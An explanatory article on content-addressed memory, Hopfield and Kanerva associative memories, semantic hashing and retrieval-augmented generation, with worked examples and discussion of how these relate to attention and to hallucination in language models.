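# Content-Addressed Memory, Semantic Hashing and Retrieval as Grounding for Language Models

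## What does it mean to store knowledge at an address set by its content?

A content-addressable memory finds an item by all or part of its content, rather than by a numeric address. Dudley Allen Buck invented the concept for computer hardware in 1955, and network equipment still uses such chips to look up routes quickly. Language models can now use the same idea. A model on its own answers from what it learned in training, but with a content-addressable memory attached, it can first receive a relevant passage and then base its answer on that.

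Such memories include neural networks that complete a partial pattern (Hopfield networks are the classic case); short binary codes that act as addresses for documents; databases of long lists of numbers; and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program gives the model passages along with the question. Much of the current interest comes from the hope that a model will make up fewer facts if it can look things up.

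### Addresses and hashes

In ordinary computer memory, an address is a number unrelated to what is stored there. Location 4,096 may hold a birthday today and part of a photograph tomorrow. To retrieve the birthday, a program must have saved its address.

Content-addressed storage computes the address from the data using a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns data of any length into a short number, the hash. Quinlan and Dorward (2002), in *Venti*, described an archive at Bell Labs that files each block of data under its own hash. Nobody can alter a block without changing its address. Two users who save the same block produce the same address, so the archive keeps one copy, and anyone who fetches a block can recompute the hash to check that the data are intact. Two different blocks could in principle have the same address, which is called a collision. With n blocks and a hash of b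 bits, the chance of any accidental collision is at most the number of pairs of blocks, n(n − 1)/2, times the chance that a given pair collides, 1/2^b. Venti's hash has 160 bits. For an exabyte of data in 8-kilobyte blocks, or about 10^14 blocks, the chance is below 10^−20.

An exact hash doesn't help in finding similar content. Git, which programmers use to keep versions of their files, also stores content under its hash. A file that reads "version 1" gets an address beginning 83baae61, and a file that reads "version 2" gets one beginning 1f7a7a47. The files differ by one character, but their addresses don't show that they are similar. Hashing a question doesn't help in finding the passage that answers it either, because the two are different texts with unrelated hashes.

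Lookup by meaning requires that a small change in content produce only a small change in address. *Discovering Binary Codes for Documents by Learning Deep Generative Models* (Hinton and Salakhutdinov, 2011) describes a method called semantic hashing, in which a trained network maps each document to a memory address, and addresses that differ from it by only a few bits hold documents with similar content. The disadvantage is that such an address depends on a particular trained network and what it learned to treat as similar, whereas Git computes the same address for the same content on every machine.

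### Embeddings and similarity scores

Most current systems use an embedding, a list of numbers that a trained model called the encoder assigns to a text. Texts that people use in similar ways get embeddings that lie close together. The reason training produces this layout is easiest to see in a language model. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains that the model represents each word or word-part as a list of numbers (a vector), predicts the next word, compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts its numbers to do better. Words that occur in similar contexts call for similar predictions, so they end up with nearby vectors. Linguists had the underlying idea in the 1950s and called it the distributional hypothesis, which holds that the contexts of a word reveal its meaning. The numbers in a vector carry information together, and a single number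 seldom has a meaning that anyone can name.

Real embeddings run to hundreds or thousands of numbers. Two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose an encoder assigns these (invented) vectors:

- "The cat is asleep": (4, 3)
- "A kitten is napping": (3, 4)
- "The bank is shut": (12, −5)

The dot product multiplies two vectors number by number and adds the results. For the cat and the kitten it is 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, which is 5, 5 and 13 for the three vectors here. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors to measure the angle between them. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

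| Pair | Words in common | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and kitten | 1 ("is") | 24 | 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96 |
| Cat and bank | 2 ("the", "is") | 33 | 33 / (5 × 13) ≈ 0.51 |
| Kitten and bank | 1 ("is") | 16 | 16 / (5 × 13) ≈ 0.25 |

Counting shared words puts the bank closer to the cat than the kitten is. The dot product does too, because the bank's vector is long and length inflates the score. Only the cosine puts the kitten closer, as a reader would want. If the encoder first rescales every vector to length 1, the dot product equals the cosine, so both give the same order.

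To search, a program embeds the query, scores it against the stored embeddings and returns the k best matches. The usual measure of success is recall@k, the share of all relevant documents that appear among the first k results. If four documents in the store are relevant to a question and three of them are in the top ten, recall@10 is 0.75. Precision is the share of the returned documents that are relevant. Both measures depend on what counts as relevant. Hinton and Salakhutdinov, for instance, counted a retrieved document as correct if it belonged to the same topic category as the query document, a much looser test than whether it answers a question.

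### Knowledge inside and outside the weights

A language model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has many billions of them. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights, without looking anything up. Large models have a great deal of this knowledge. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% of answers correct.

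Rare facts are the weak spot, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical reason. Take birthdays. No pattern connects a person's name to a date, so a model can only have memorised the date or not. Kalai and colleagues turn the model into a judge: if it gives a statement a probability above a certain threshold, the statement counts as valid, and otherwise as an error. They then suppose a test in which half the statements are valid and half are randomly chosen errors. If the judge misclassifies a share err_iiv of them, the rate at which the model itself generates errors obeys

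err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after the first stage of training. For birthdays the middle term is also small, since each correct date has 364 incorrect alternatives. When both correction terms are small, a model that misjudges some share of the statements in an area will generate falsehoods there at roughly twice that rate or more. One consequence is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

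The bound applies to a model that has just finished that first stage. It does not make false answers inevitable, because a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that finished products still guess because of the way developers test them. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but cannot lower it.

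Facts also go out of date. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose training data end in September 2023. If a user asks it about the latest Summer Olympics, it answers Tokyo, which was correct at the cutoff but wrong after the 2024 Paris games. With an external store, an editor can add a passage about Paris without changing the model. Deletion is also easier, because a database has an entry to remove, whereas training spreads a fact over many weights that also encode other facts. A stored passage can also be cited, so readers can check it.

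No single kind of address serves all of these purposes equally well. In Venti, neither users nor administrators can delete or modify a block. This is excellent for citation, since a hash can never come to refer to a different text, but bad when text needs to be deleted. An embedding helps match a question to a passage that uses different words, but it does not identify the exact wording, because a lightly edited passage may have almost the same embedding.

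### What counts as a hallucination

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) uses an example to show how differently researchers use the word "hallucination". A model reads the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London". A user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while one who works on general question answering might not, because the reply is true.

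They propose that every study specify a reference world (what counts as true), a view (which part of that world the model can see) and a conflict policy (which source wins when sources disagree). An output counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those choices. A claim that nobody can settle counts as unknown. Earlier work on summarisation was stricter and counted any statement that the document did not support as a hallucination, even a true one.

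Kalai and colleagues instead define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. Bang and colleagues define them as output that is inconsistent with the training data or with the text in front of the model, so they would count the answer "Tokyo" as a factual error, not a hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the same distinction because checking factuality requires an outside authority, while checking for hallucination requires only the evidence the model was supposed to use. A definition broad enough for most of this work is a statement presented as fact that is false or that the given source does not support. Any particular figure still needs to be read with the definition used in its study.

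The hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis publishes shows why. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4%. Fable 5.2, the leader on accuracy, has a net score of 67 on a scale where equal numbers of right and wrong answers give zero. If that score is correct answers minus wrong ones, Fable 5.2 gives about 12 wrong answers per hundred questions, more than half of the 21 it does not get right. A model can know more than its rivals and still often guess when it does not know the answer.

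For a system that looks things up, the most important distinction is between getting a fact wrong and departing from the supplied source. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which the supplied text says Google was founded in 2001, but the model answers 1998. The model's answer is correct but unfaithful to the text, since a faithful answer would have repeated the wrong date.

One model can be better than another at answering from memory but worse at keeping to a given document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored models separately on questions they had to answer from memory and on long answers that had to stay within a given document. OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% from memory and 36.2% with documents, while Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% and 62.1%. The question sets differ, so the gap between one model's two scores means little, and both models are now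 old. But the two models rank in opposite order on the two tests, which would be odd if both tests measured a single skill.

### Two senses of grounding

Engineers call an answer grounded when an identifiable text supports it (source grounding). Philosophers more often mean referential grounding, the connection between a symbol and the thing in the world it is about, such as the word "Paris" and the city. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five uses of the term. The closest to the engineers' use is what they call epistemic grounding, a link between language and a store of information, and their examples include a retrieval database. Source grounding requires more than this link, because a model can have a database attached and still write an answer that nothing in the database supports.

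*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) gives the classic statement of the philosophers' worry, using the example of someone who has to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every entry explains symbols with more symbols, so the learner never reaches anything the symbols stand for. Retrieval seems to leave a language model in much the same position with a larger dictionary, because it returns more text.

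So a system can have source grounding without referential grounding. The sentence about Holmes fully supports the answer "221B Baker Street", though Holmes never existed. A witness who remembers the colour of a car has referential grounding but no document to cite. Researchers disagree about whether language models have any referential grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some do, through the causal history that connects their training to the world, especially training on human feedback. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) bases its argument on the traces that human acts of referring have left in language, which training can turn into stable numerical relations. Neither argument depends on a database, and a correct citation is not evidence for either.

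### The chain from store to answer

The hope is that a model looking facts up by meaning will make fewer false or unsupported statements. Liu and colleagues offer a reason to expect this, since retrieval enlarges the model's view of the reference world. They expect it to help a lot where that world consists of separate facts in documents, but little where the answer has to be inferred or where the relevant world is the state of a running program.

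Even for plain facts, four things have to go right. One example is the earlier question about the latest Summer Olympics, asked of a system in 2025.

1. The right item is in the store. If the newest passage dates from 2021, a perfect search will return Tokyo.
2. Its address is right. The encoder may place a passage about Paris among travel articles, because most of its words concern hotels and trains.
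3. The query reaches it. The question's embedding may lie closer to a dozen older passages about "the latest Olympics", and the system may pass on only ten.
4. The model uses it. The passage may be there in the prompt while the answer still comes from the weights, or from a misreading.

Small failure rates compound along such a chain. If each of the four steps succeeds 95% of the time, given that the steps before it did, the whole chain succeeds 0.95^4 of the time, or about 81%. Recall@k covers only the second and third steps, since it is measured against a fixed store and doesn't evaluate what the model writes. On the fourth step, Liu and colleagues point out that even with perfect retrieval, a model may misinterpret the facts or fail to resolve a conflict between them and its parametric knowledge.

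A broken chain doesn't always lead to a falsehood, since the model may know the answer anyway or admit that it found nothing. The outcome depends partly on the incentives that Kalai and colleagues describe, and they state that their analysis also covers models with search and retrieval. If developers reward guessing over admitting ignorance, better search gives the model fewer occasions to guess but doesn't remove its tendency to do so.

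## How does an associative memory recall a whole pattern from a part?

An associative memory returns a whole stored pattern when given part of it or a version with errors. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, used the example of a stored reference to a physics paper, "H. A. Kramers & G. H. Wannier Phys. Rev. 60, 252 (1941)". The input "& Wannier, (1941)" might be enough to retrieve the whole entry, and an ideal memory would retrieve it even with the misspelling "Vannier".

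Hopfield's network has many stable states, ideally one for each stored item. The input starts the network near one of these states, and the network then changes step by step until it reaches that state, much as a ball on hilly ground rolls to the bottom of the nearest valley. Storing an item means shaping the ground so that a valley bottom corresponds to that item. Recall therefore doesn't require comparing the input with a list of entries.

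### Storage and recall in Hopfield's network

The network has N units, and each is either on (+1) or off (−1). Hopfield mostly wrote 1 and 0, but the ±1 version is simpler and holds more. Every pair of units i and j shares a connection with a weight T_ij. To store a set of patterns, multiply the two units' values in each pattern and add up the products:

T_ij = Σ_s x_i^s x_j^s, with T_ii = 0

The weight between two units is positive if they usually agree across the stored patterns and negative if they usually differ. For recall, the units start at the values in the cue, then update one at a time in random order. Each unit multiplies the other units' values by its weights, adds up the results, and becomes +1 if the total is positive or −1 if it is negative.

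Hopfield defined an energy for every state of the network, which plays the part of height in the picture of the ball:

E = −½ Σ_{i≠j} T_ij x_i x_j

When a unit changes state, the energy changes by minus the product of that change and the unit's total input. The update rule gives the change and the input the same sign, so the energy can only fall. The network has a finite number of states, so it must eventually stop changing.

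Take a network of eight units that stores two patterns:

- A: + + + + − − − −
- B: + − + − + − + −

The cue is A with its first two units wrong. Unit 1 has a weight of +2 with unit 3, because the two agree in both patterns, and −2 with units 6 and 8. Its other weights are zero. Its total input is 2 × 1 + (−2) × (−1) + (−2) × (−1) = 6, so it switches to +1. The sum for unit 2 is also 6.

| Step | State | Energy |
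|---|---|---|
| Cue | − − + + − − − − | 0 |
| Unit 1 updates | + − + + − − − − | −12 |
| Unit 2 updates | + + + + − − − − | −24 |

The other six units already have the right values and keep them, so the network reaches A whatever the order of the updates.

### Capacity and spurious states

All the patterns share the same weights, so they interfere. When the network is in one of its stored states, that pattern contributes N − 1 to each unit's total input, in the right direction. The other patterns also contribute, but if the patterns are random, these contributions have random signs and typically add up to about √(pN) for p patterns. The stored pattern's contribution outweighs them as long as p is a small enough fraction of N, so capacity grows in proportion to the number of units.

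In Hopfield's simulations with 100 units, the network recalled five random patterns almost perfectly. With fifteen, about half of the patterns led to a stable state with fewer than five errors, and the rest led to quite different states. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, calculated that the limit for very large networks and random patterns is about 0.138 patterns per unit. Just below that limit, only 1.5% of the units in a recalled pattern are wrong, but just above it, the states that resemble the stored patterns disappear. Recall without any errors requires storing fewer patterns, about N/(2 ln N) for a network of N units. For 10,000 units, that is roughly 540 patterns, compared with 1,380 if a small fraction of errors is allowed.

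A network can also have stable states that nobody stored, called spurious states. If we add a third pattern to the example, C = + − + − − + − +, a majority vote of A, B and C at each unit gives + − + − − − − −. This state differs from every stored pattern in two places, yet each unit's total input has the sign the unit already has, so a cue that reaches this state stays there. Its energy is −12, compared with −20 for each of the three stored patterns, so its valley is shallower than theirs.

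When Hopfield started a 30-unit network with five stored patterns from random states, about 85% of the runs ended in a stored pattern or its mirror image (every unit reversed), and 10% ended in spurious states, which were stable but had no obvious meaning. Amit and colleagues found that in large networks, mixtures of three random patterns are stable only at loads below about 0.03 patterns per unit. Other spurious states resemble none of the stored patterns and exist at every load. Above a load of 0.051, they have lower energy than the stored patterns. Recall still works there because the network settles into a nearby energy minimum rather than the lowest one.

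Similar patterns can interfere with each other well below the limit. Hopfield stored seven random patterns in 100 units and added an eighth that differed from one of them in only 30, 20 or 10 units. At 30, both similar patterns were usually stable. At 20, the network usually still had two separate stable states, but they differed slightly from the stored patterns. At 10, the two had often merged into one. He also noted that with thresholds at zero the network is a "forced categorizer", which returns something for any cue. With higher thresholds, an unfamiliar cue is likely to end with every unit off, which can be used as a signal that the cue is unfamiliar.

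### Kanerva's sparse distributed memory

Pentti Kanerva's sparse distributed memory, the other well-known early design, looks more like ordinary computer memory. *Sparse Distributed Memory and Related Models* (Kanerva, 1992) describes a version with 1,000-bit addresses. No machine could have a location for each of the 2^1000 possible addresses, so the memory has a million locations at random addresses. To store a word, it activates every location within a fixed Hamming distance (the number of bits in which two codes differ) of the word's address. Each location has one counter for each bit of the word, and the memory adds one to the counter in every activated location if the bit is 1 and subtracts one if it is 0. To read, the memory adds up each bit's counters across all the locations near the cue, then outputs 1 if the total is positive and 0 if it is negative.

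Such a memory tolerates errors because two random 1,000-bit addresses differ in about 500 places, give or take 16. A cue with 100 wrong bits is still far closer to its original than to anything unrelated. Keeler (1986) pointed out in *Comparison Between Sparsely Distributed Memory and Hopfield-type Neural Network Models* that a designer can increase the capacity of Kanerva's memory by adding locations, without making the patterns longer, whereas a Hopfield network's capacity is tied to the length of its patterns. For the same amount of hardware, though, the two store the same number of bits.

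### From squared matches to softmax

Hopfield's energy is, apart from a constant, minus half the sum of the squared dot products between the current state and each stored pattern. Squaring gives the best match only a weak advantage. If one pattern has a dot product of 8 with the state and another has 4, their squares are in the ratio 4 to 1, their fourth powers 16 to 1, and their exponentials about 55 to 1. Steeper functions therefore reduce interference from poor matches.

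In 2016 Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield used this to build what they called dense associative memories. With the nth power in place of the square, the number of patterns grows like d^(n−1), where d is the number of units. Demircigil and colleagues went on to the exponential in 2017 and reached 2^(d/2) patterns, though at that load the valleys become so narrow that a cue needs to be almost perfect. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended the exponential version from on/off units to vectors of ordinary numbers, such as embeddings. With stored vectors x_1 to x_N and a current state q, the update is

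q_new = Σ_i w_i x_i, where w_i = exp(β x_i·q) / Σ_j exp(β x_j·q)

The formula for the weights, called softmax, turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the highest score dominates. Ramsauer and colleagues defined an energy for this network too, and proved that repeated updates make the energy converge.

The same formula appears inside the transformer, the design behind most current language models. At an attention step, the model computes a query vector for the token it is processing, and a key vector and a value vector for each token it can attend to. It scores each key against the query, divides the scores by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a key, and applies softmax to get weights. It then returns the weighted average of the values. If the query is the state, the keys are the stored patterns and β is 1/√d_k,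 the weights are exactly those of one Hopfield update. The Hopfield update returns an average of the keys, while attention applies one more learned matrix and returns an average of the values. A transformer also makes only one update per attention step instead of repeating it until the state settles.

Kanerva's memory uses nearly the same formula. The number of locations that a cue shares with a stored pattern falls almost exponentially as the Hamming distance between them grows, so the weights in the memory's majority vote are nearly softmax weights. Bricken and Pehlevan (2021), in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, showed that the approximation holds for vectors of length 1 and a suitable β, and reported that trained GPT-2 models satisfy these conditions.

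### Blended recall

Softmax never gives any item a weight of exactly zero, so every recall is a blend to some degree. Suppose two stored items score 0.90 and 0.88 against a query. The ratio of their weights is exp(β × 0.02), which depends only on β and the gap between the scores. Repeating the update changes the weights again. To see how, suppose also that the two items are unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.95, and that the memory contains nothing else.

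| Inverse temperature β | Weights after one update | Weights once settled |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.86 and 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.99 and 0.01 |

At β = 10, the network settles halfway between the two items, even if it starts from one of them. Ramsauer and colleagues use the term "metastable state" for a resting point that averages a group of similar patterns. For two unit vectors with cosine similarity c, the halfway point is stable whenever β is below 2/(1 − c), which is 40 here. Above that, each item has its own resting point. If no pattern stands out from the rest, the network settles near the average of all the stored patterns.

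Poor matches also matter if there are enough of them. With 1,000 unrelated items added, each scoring 0.50, the unrelated items take about 91% of the total weight after one update at β = 10, and the best item gets only 5%. At β = 100 their share is negligible.

This is why the capacity theorem depends on separation. Ramsauer and colleagues define the separation of a pattern as its dot product with itself minus its largest dot product with any other pattern:

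Δ_i = x_i·x_i − max_{j≠i} x_i·x_j

If the cue and the resting point are close enough to the pattern, the distance between the resting point and the pattern is at most 2e(N − 1)M exp(−βΔ_i), where M is the length of the longest pattern. This bound grows in proportion to the number of other patterns, N − 1, and shrinks exponentially as the separation Δ_i increases.

The theorem covers random patterns on a sphere. With probability 1 − p, the network can store at least √p · c^((d−1)/4) of them, where c depends on β, on the size of the sphere and slightly on d. A pattern is stored if it has its own region of cues and every cue in that region leads to a single point there. In one of the paper's cases, with 75 dimensions, p = 0.001 and c about 1.37, the theorem guarantees only 11 patterns. With 1,000 dimensions and the same β, the formula gives more than 10^30. But the sphere's radius grows with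 the number of dimensions in these settings, so for vectors rescaled to length 1, the 1,000-dimension case corresponds to a β of about 1,000, far sharper than anything in the table.

Random patterns in 1,000 dimensions are also nearly at right angles to one another, unlike the vectors for real facts. *Attention Is Not Retention* (2026) gives a cosine similarity of about 0.7 for two statements about French cities, and reports that recall from a memory of such overlapping vectors collapsed once it held somewhere between 20 and 75 facts. Exact hash addresses don't overlap, so a memory that uses them avoids this interference but can't look facts up by meaning.

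Another remedy is to replace softmax with a function that can give a weight of exactly zero. Santos, Niculae and colleagues (2024) proved in *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* that such a network can return a stored pattern exactly, in one update, and still has exponential capacity. With sparsemax, one such function, the highest-scoring item has to lead every other by at least 1/β, so a gap of 0.02 needs a β of at least 50. At β = 10, sparsemax still blends the two items, with weights of 0.60 and 0.40. Even when recall is exact, the network returns the item with the highest score, which may be the wrong one.

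### Is blending a cause of hallucination?

The equivalence with attention doesn't establish that a language model's invented facts are spurious states, partly because attention searches the tokens of the current text, while facts from training are stored in the weights. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) cites earlier findings that the feed-forward layers, which sit between the attention layers, act as associative memories for these facts. An experiment by Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, is consistent with this. Training only the attention layers of a small model on new facts taught it about 1% of them, while training only the feed-forward layers taught it 94%.

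Blending also happens in normal operation. Ramsauer and colleagues found that attention mostly averages over everything in a transformer's first layers and over subsets in its higher layers. Later layers turn the blended vector into probabilities for the next token, so a mixture of Paris and Lyon may still come out as "Paris".

Some errors look like fused memories. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for 100 computer science references without letting it search. Only 15 were completely correct. One wrong entry named Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who wrote two well-known papers with almost identical titles, but its title included "A Review and New Perspectives", a phrase from neither. Niimi compares this to a spurious state in a Hopfield network, but calls the comparison a conceptual analogy, not proof of a mechanism. Most of the errors followed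 a simpler pattern, with the model getting more details wrong about less-cited works.

Kaplan and colleagues offer better evidence that overlap causes errors, because they varied it directly. They trained models on invented facts about entities with either realistic names or random codes. After learning that "Bergadena" is in Greece, a model began making mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning the same about "Loc_fcfb42" had no such effect, and even a million facts about random codes did almost no damage. This resembles Hopfield's fused patterns more than softmax blending, because the damage happens when the model stores new facts, not when it recalls old ones. The experiment covers only one kind of hallucination, a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before the extra training.

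Tests of recall from the prompt have mixed results. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) analysed about 15,000 errors by 54 models that had to recall one of several values listed for the same item. In fewer than 1% of the errors, the model gave a value that wasn't in the list. Usually it gave another value from the list or none at all. *Unable to Forget* (2025), however, reports that answers do become hallucinatory when there are very many competing values. Blending could explain why a model chooses the wrong value from the list, since a blended vector can still produce a real word, but the same error can happen without blending.

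The clearest false memories come from models that compress their input. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) borrows a test from psychology in which a person reads a list of related words (bed, rest, dream) and then often remembers a related word that was not on it (sleep). The models in the study combine attention with recurrent layers, which compress the text into a state of fixed size. With only the recurrent part in use, the four models wrongly identified the related missing word as part of the list 45% to 99% of the time. For unrelated missing words, the rate was 10% or less in three of the four. A recurrent state stores many items in the same set of numbers, as Hopfield's weights do, whereas attention keeps a separate key for each token.

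Two other papers from 2026 use the language of valleys differently. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) describes true and false answers as paths that a model falls into while it writes. Moving internal activity from a false answer into a true one at a single step spoiled the true answer in 58% to 67% of cases, while moving activity from a true answer into a false one corrected it in 29% at best. *Hallucination Basins* (2026) uses the term for internal states that hardly depend on the input. Neither kind of valley is a stored pattern, so these results don't show that similar memories have merged.

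Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, compared models with and without attention that had learned from the same data. The largest of each kind, with 2.8 billion parameters, answered 3 of 200 difficult factual questions correctly. These scores are too low to rule out a small role for attention in recalling facts. Attention made a clearer difference when the prompt contained a false statement. The model with attention repeated it in 650 of 666 cases, and the one without in 566. Sadi and colleagues also took 111 wrong answers from three chat models and asked each model for the missed fact again, on its own. The models answered correctly in only 2 cases. In nearly all the others, there was no correct memory for a similar one to blend with.

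## How does semantic hashing turn meaning into a memory address?

In semantic hashing, a trained network gives each document a short binary code that serves as its memory address. Similar documents get addresses that differ in only a few bits. To find documents like a given one, a program computes that document's code, flips every combination of a few bits, and reads the documents stored at the resulting addresses, without comparing the query with the rest of the collection.

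### From word counts to a binary code

In *Semantic Hashing* (2007), Salakhutdinov and Hinton started from word counts. They removed very common words such as "the", reduced the others to their stems and kept the 2,000 most frequent, so each document became a list of 2,000 counts. This discards word order and any name too rare to be among the 2,000.

The first part of the network is a restricted Boltzmann machine. It has a layer of word units, a layer of on/off feature units, and connections only between the two layers. Given a document, each feature turns on with a probability that depends on the weighted word counts. The machine then works backwards from the features to a reconstruction of the counts. Training changes the weight between word i and feature j by

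Δw_ij = ε(⟨v_i h_j⟩_data − ⟨v_i h_j⟩_recon)

Here v_i is the count of the word, h_j is 1 if the feature is on and 0 if it is off, ε is a small step size, and the angle brackets stand for averages over documents. The first term resembles Hopfield's storage rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. The second subtracts what the network already produces by itself, so learning slows as the reconstructions approach the data.

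The first machine's features become the training data for a second machine, whose features become the training data for a third. For 128-bit codes, the layers had 2,000, 500, 500 and 128 units. After this layer-by-layer pretraining, Salakhutdinov and Hinton added a mirror image of the stack to turn the code back into word counts. This made the network an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. They then fine-tuned all the weights together to improve the reconstructions. Without fine-tuning, the deep network was hardly better than a single layer of features.

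The middle layer still has to become binary. A code unit's output can be any number between 0 and 1, so the network might use 0.3 for one kind of document and 0.4 for another, and rounding would erase the difference. To prevent this, Salakhutdinov and Hinton added random noise with a standard deviation of 4 to each code unit's input during fine-tuning. Outputs of 0.3 and 0.4 come from inputs of −0.85 and −0.41, and the noise is much larger than the gap between them. But it rarely changes the sign of an input of −10 or +10. To pass information through the layer reliably, the network has to make the inputs strongly negative or strongly positive, which puts the outputs close to 0 or 1. A threshold then turns the outputs into bits with little loss.

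In *Using Very Deep Autoencoders for Content-Based Image Retrieval*, Krizhevsky and Hinton later used a simpler method to get binary codes. They rounded the outputs when computing a reconstruction but ignored the rounding when adjusting the weights, and reported that this worked as well as adding noise.

### The first results

Salakhutdinov and Hinton tested the method on 18,845 newsgroup posts about 20 topics and on 804,414 Reuters news stories, using half of the Reuters stories for training. A newsgroup post counted as relevant if it had the same topic label as the query document, while a Reuters story's relevance depended on how closely its labels matched the query's. The baselines included TF-IDF, which compares word counts directly and gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection, and latent semantic analysis (LSA), which compresses the counts with a linear method.

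The 128-bit codes did better than LSA with 128 real numbers per document. TF-IDF was slightly more accurate than the codes for the first few results. The best approach used the codes to select the top 100 posts or top 1,000 news stories and TF-IDF to rank them. This did better than using TF-IDF alone on the whole collection, so the codes must have removed some documents that had the right words but the wrong topic.

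A 128-bit code is too long to use as an address, so in that test the program compared the query's code with every other code, which took 3.6 milliseconds per million documents. To look documents up by address, they trained 20-bit codes and stored pointers to 402,207 Reuters stories at those addresses. Reading every address that differed from the query's by at most 4 bits produced a shortlist of about 2,500 stories in 0.5 milliseconds, and ranking them with TF-IDF took another 10 milliseconds. Locality-sensitive hashing, the fastest method at the time, took about 500 milliseconds and was less accurate. Using TF-IDF on only the shortlist again gave better results than using it on all the stories.

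### How many addresses are nearby?

The addresses within r bits of a given code form a Hamming ball. For a code of b bits, the ball contains

C(b, 0) + C(b, 1) + … + C(b, r)

addresses, where C(b, k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits to flip. For 32 bits and a radius of 4, this is 1 + 32 + 496 + 4,960 + 35,960 = 41,449. The table shows what such a ball would hold if 400,000 documents were spread evenly over all the addresses.

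| Code length | All addresses | Addresses within 4 bits | Documents within 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 65,536 | 2,517 | about 15,000 |
| 20 bits | about 1 million | 6,196 | about 2,400 |
| 32 bits | about 4.3 billion | 41,449 | about 4 |
| 128 bits | about 3.4 × 10^38 | about 11 million | practically none |

At 16 bits, about six documents share each address, and the code doesn't distinguish them. At 32 bits, the program reads 41,449 addresses to find four documents, and it misses any relevant document five bits away. Widening the radius to 5 adds 201,376 addresses but only about 19 documents. At 128 bits, a program could read 11 million addresses and find only near-duplicates. The best length for direct lookup is therefore close to the length that averages one document per address, which is about 19 bits for 400,000 documents and 30 for a billion.

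Even with a suitable code length, searching the Hamming ball misses many similar documents. With a billion documents and 30-bit codes, a ball of radius 5 contains about 175,000 documents, and Hinton and Salakhutdinov thought it unlikely that these would include most of the very similar ones. Training the network to reconstruct word counts doesn't force similar documents to have similar codes, so documents on the same subject can end up in distant regions of the address space.

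Longer codes can still work as addresses if the program cuts them into pieces. *A Survey on Deep Text Hashing* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as multi-index hashing, which keeps a separate table for each piece. Suppose a 128-bit code consists of eight 16-bit pieces. Two codes that differ in at most seven bits must match exactly on at least one piece, since seven differences can't affect all eight. Eight lookups therefore replace the roughly 100 billion needed to try every code within seven bits of the query. With 400,000 evenly spread documents, the eight lookups also return about 50 unrelated candidates, whose full codes the program can quickly compare with the query's.

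### Why close texts can get different codes

Locality-sensitive hashing needs no training. It draws hash functions at random from a family in which similar items are more likely to get the same value. Charikar's *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms* (2002) introduced the version that suits embeddings. This version draws random hyperplanes through the origin. A hyperplane divides a many-dimensional space in two, as a line divides a sheet of paper. For each hyperplane, the method records one bit showing which side the vector is on.

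A random hyperplane separates two vectors at an angle of θ degrees with probability θ/180. Texts on opposite sides of the hyperplane get different bits, no matter how close they are. Two texts at an angle of 20 degrees therefore agree on each bit with probability 1 − 20/180, or about 0.89, and on all 32 bits only about 2% of the time. They differ in 3.6 bits on average. A search that allows up to 4 differing bits would find the match about 72% of the time.

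A program can keep several tables, each with its own random hyperplanes, and look up one address in each instead of searching a ball of nearby addresses. Two similar texts may get different addresses in one table, but they are unlikely to do so in every table. If two texts agree on each bit with probability p, the chance that they share an address in at least one of L tables with k-bit addresses is 1 − (1 − p^k)^L.

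| Angle between texts | One table of 32 bits | Twenty tables of 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 20° | 2.3% | 96% |
| 40° | 0.03% | 30% |
| 60° | 0.0002% | 3% |
| 90° | practically 0 | 0.03% |

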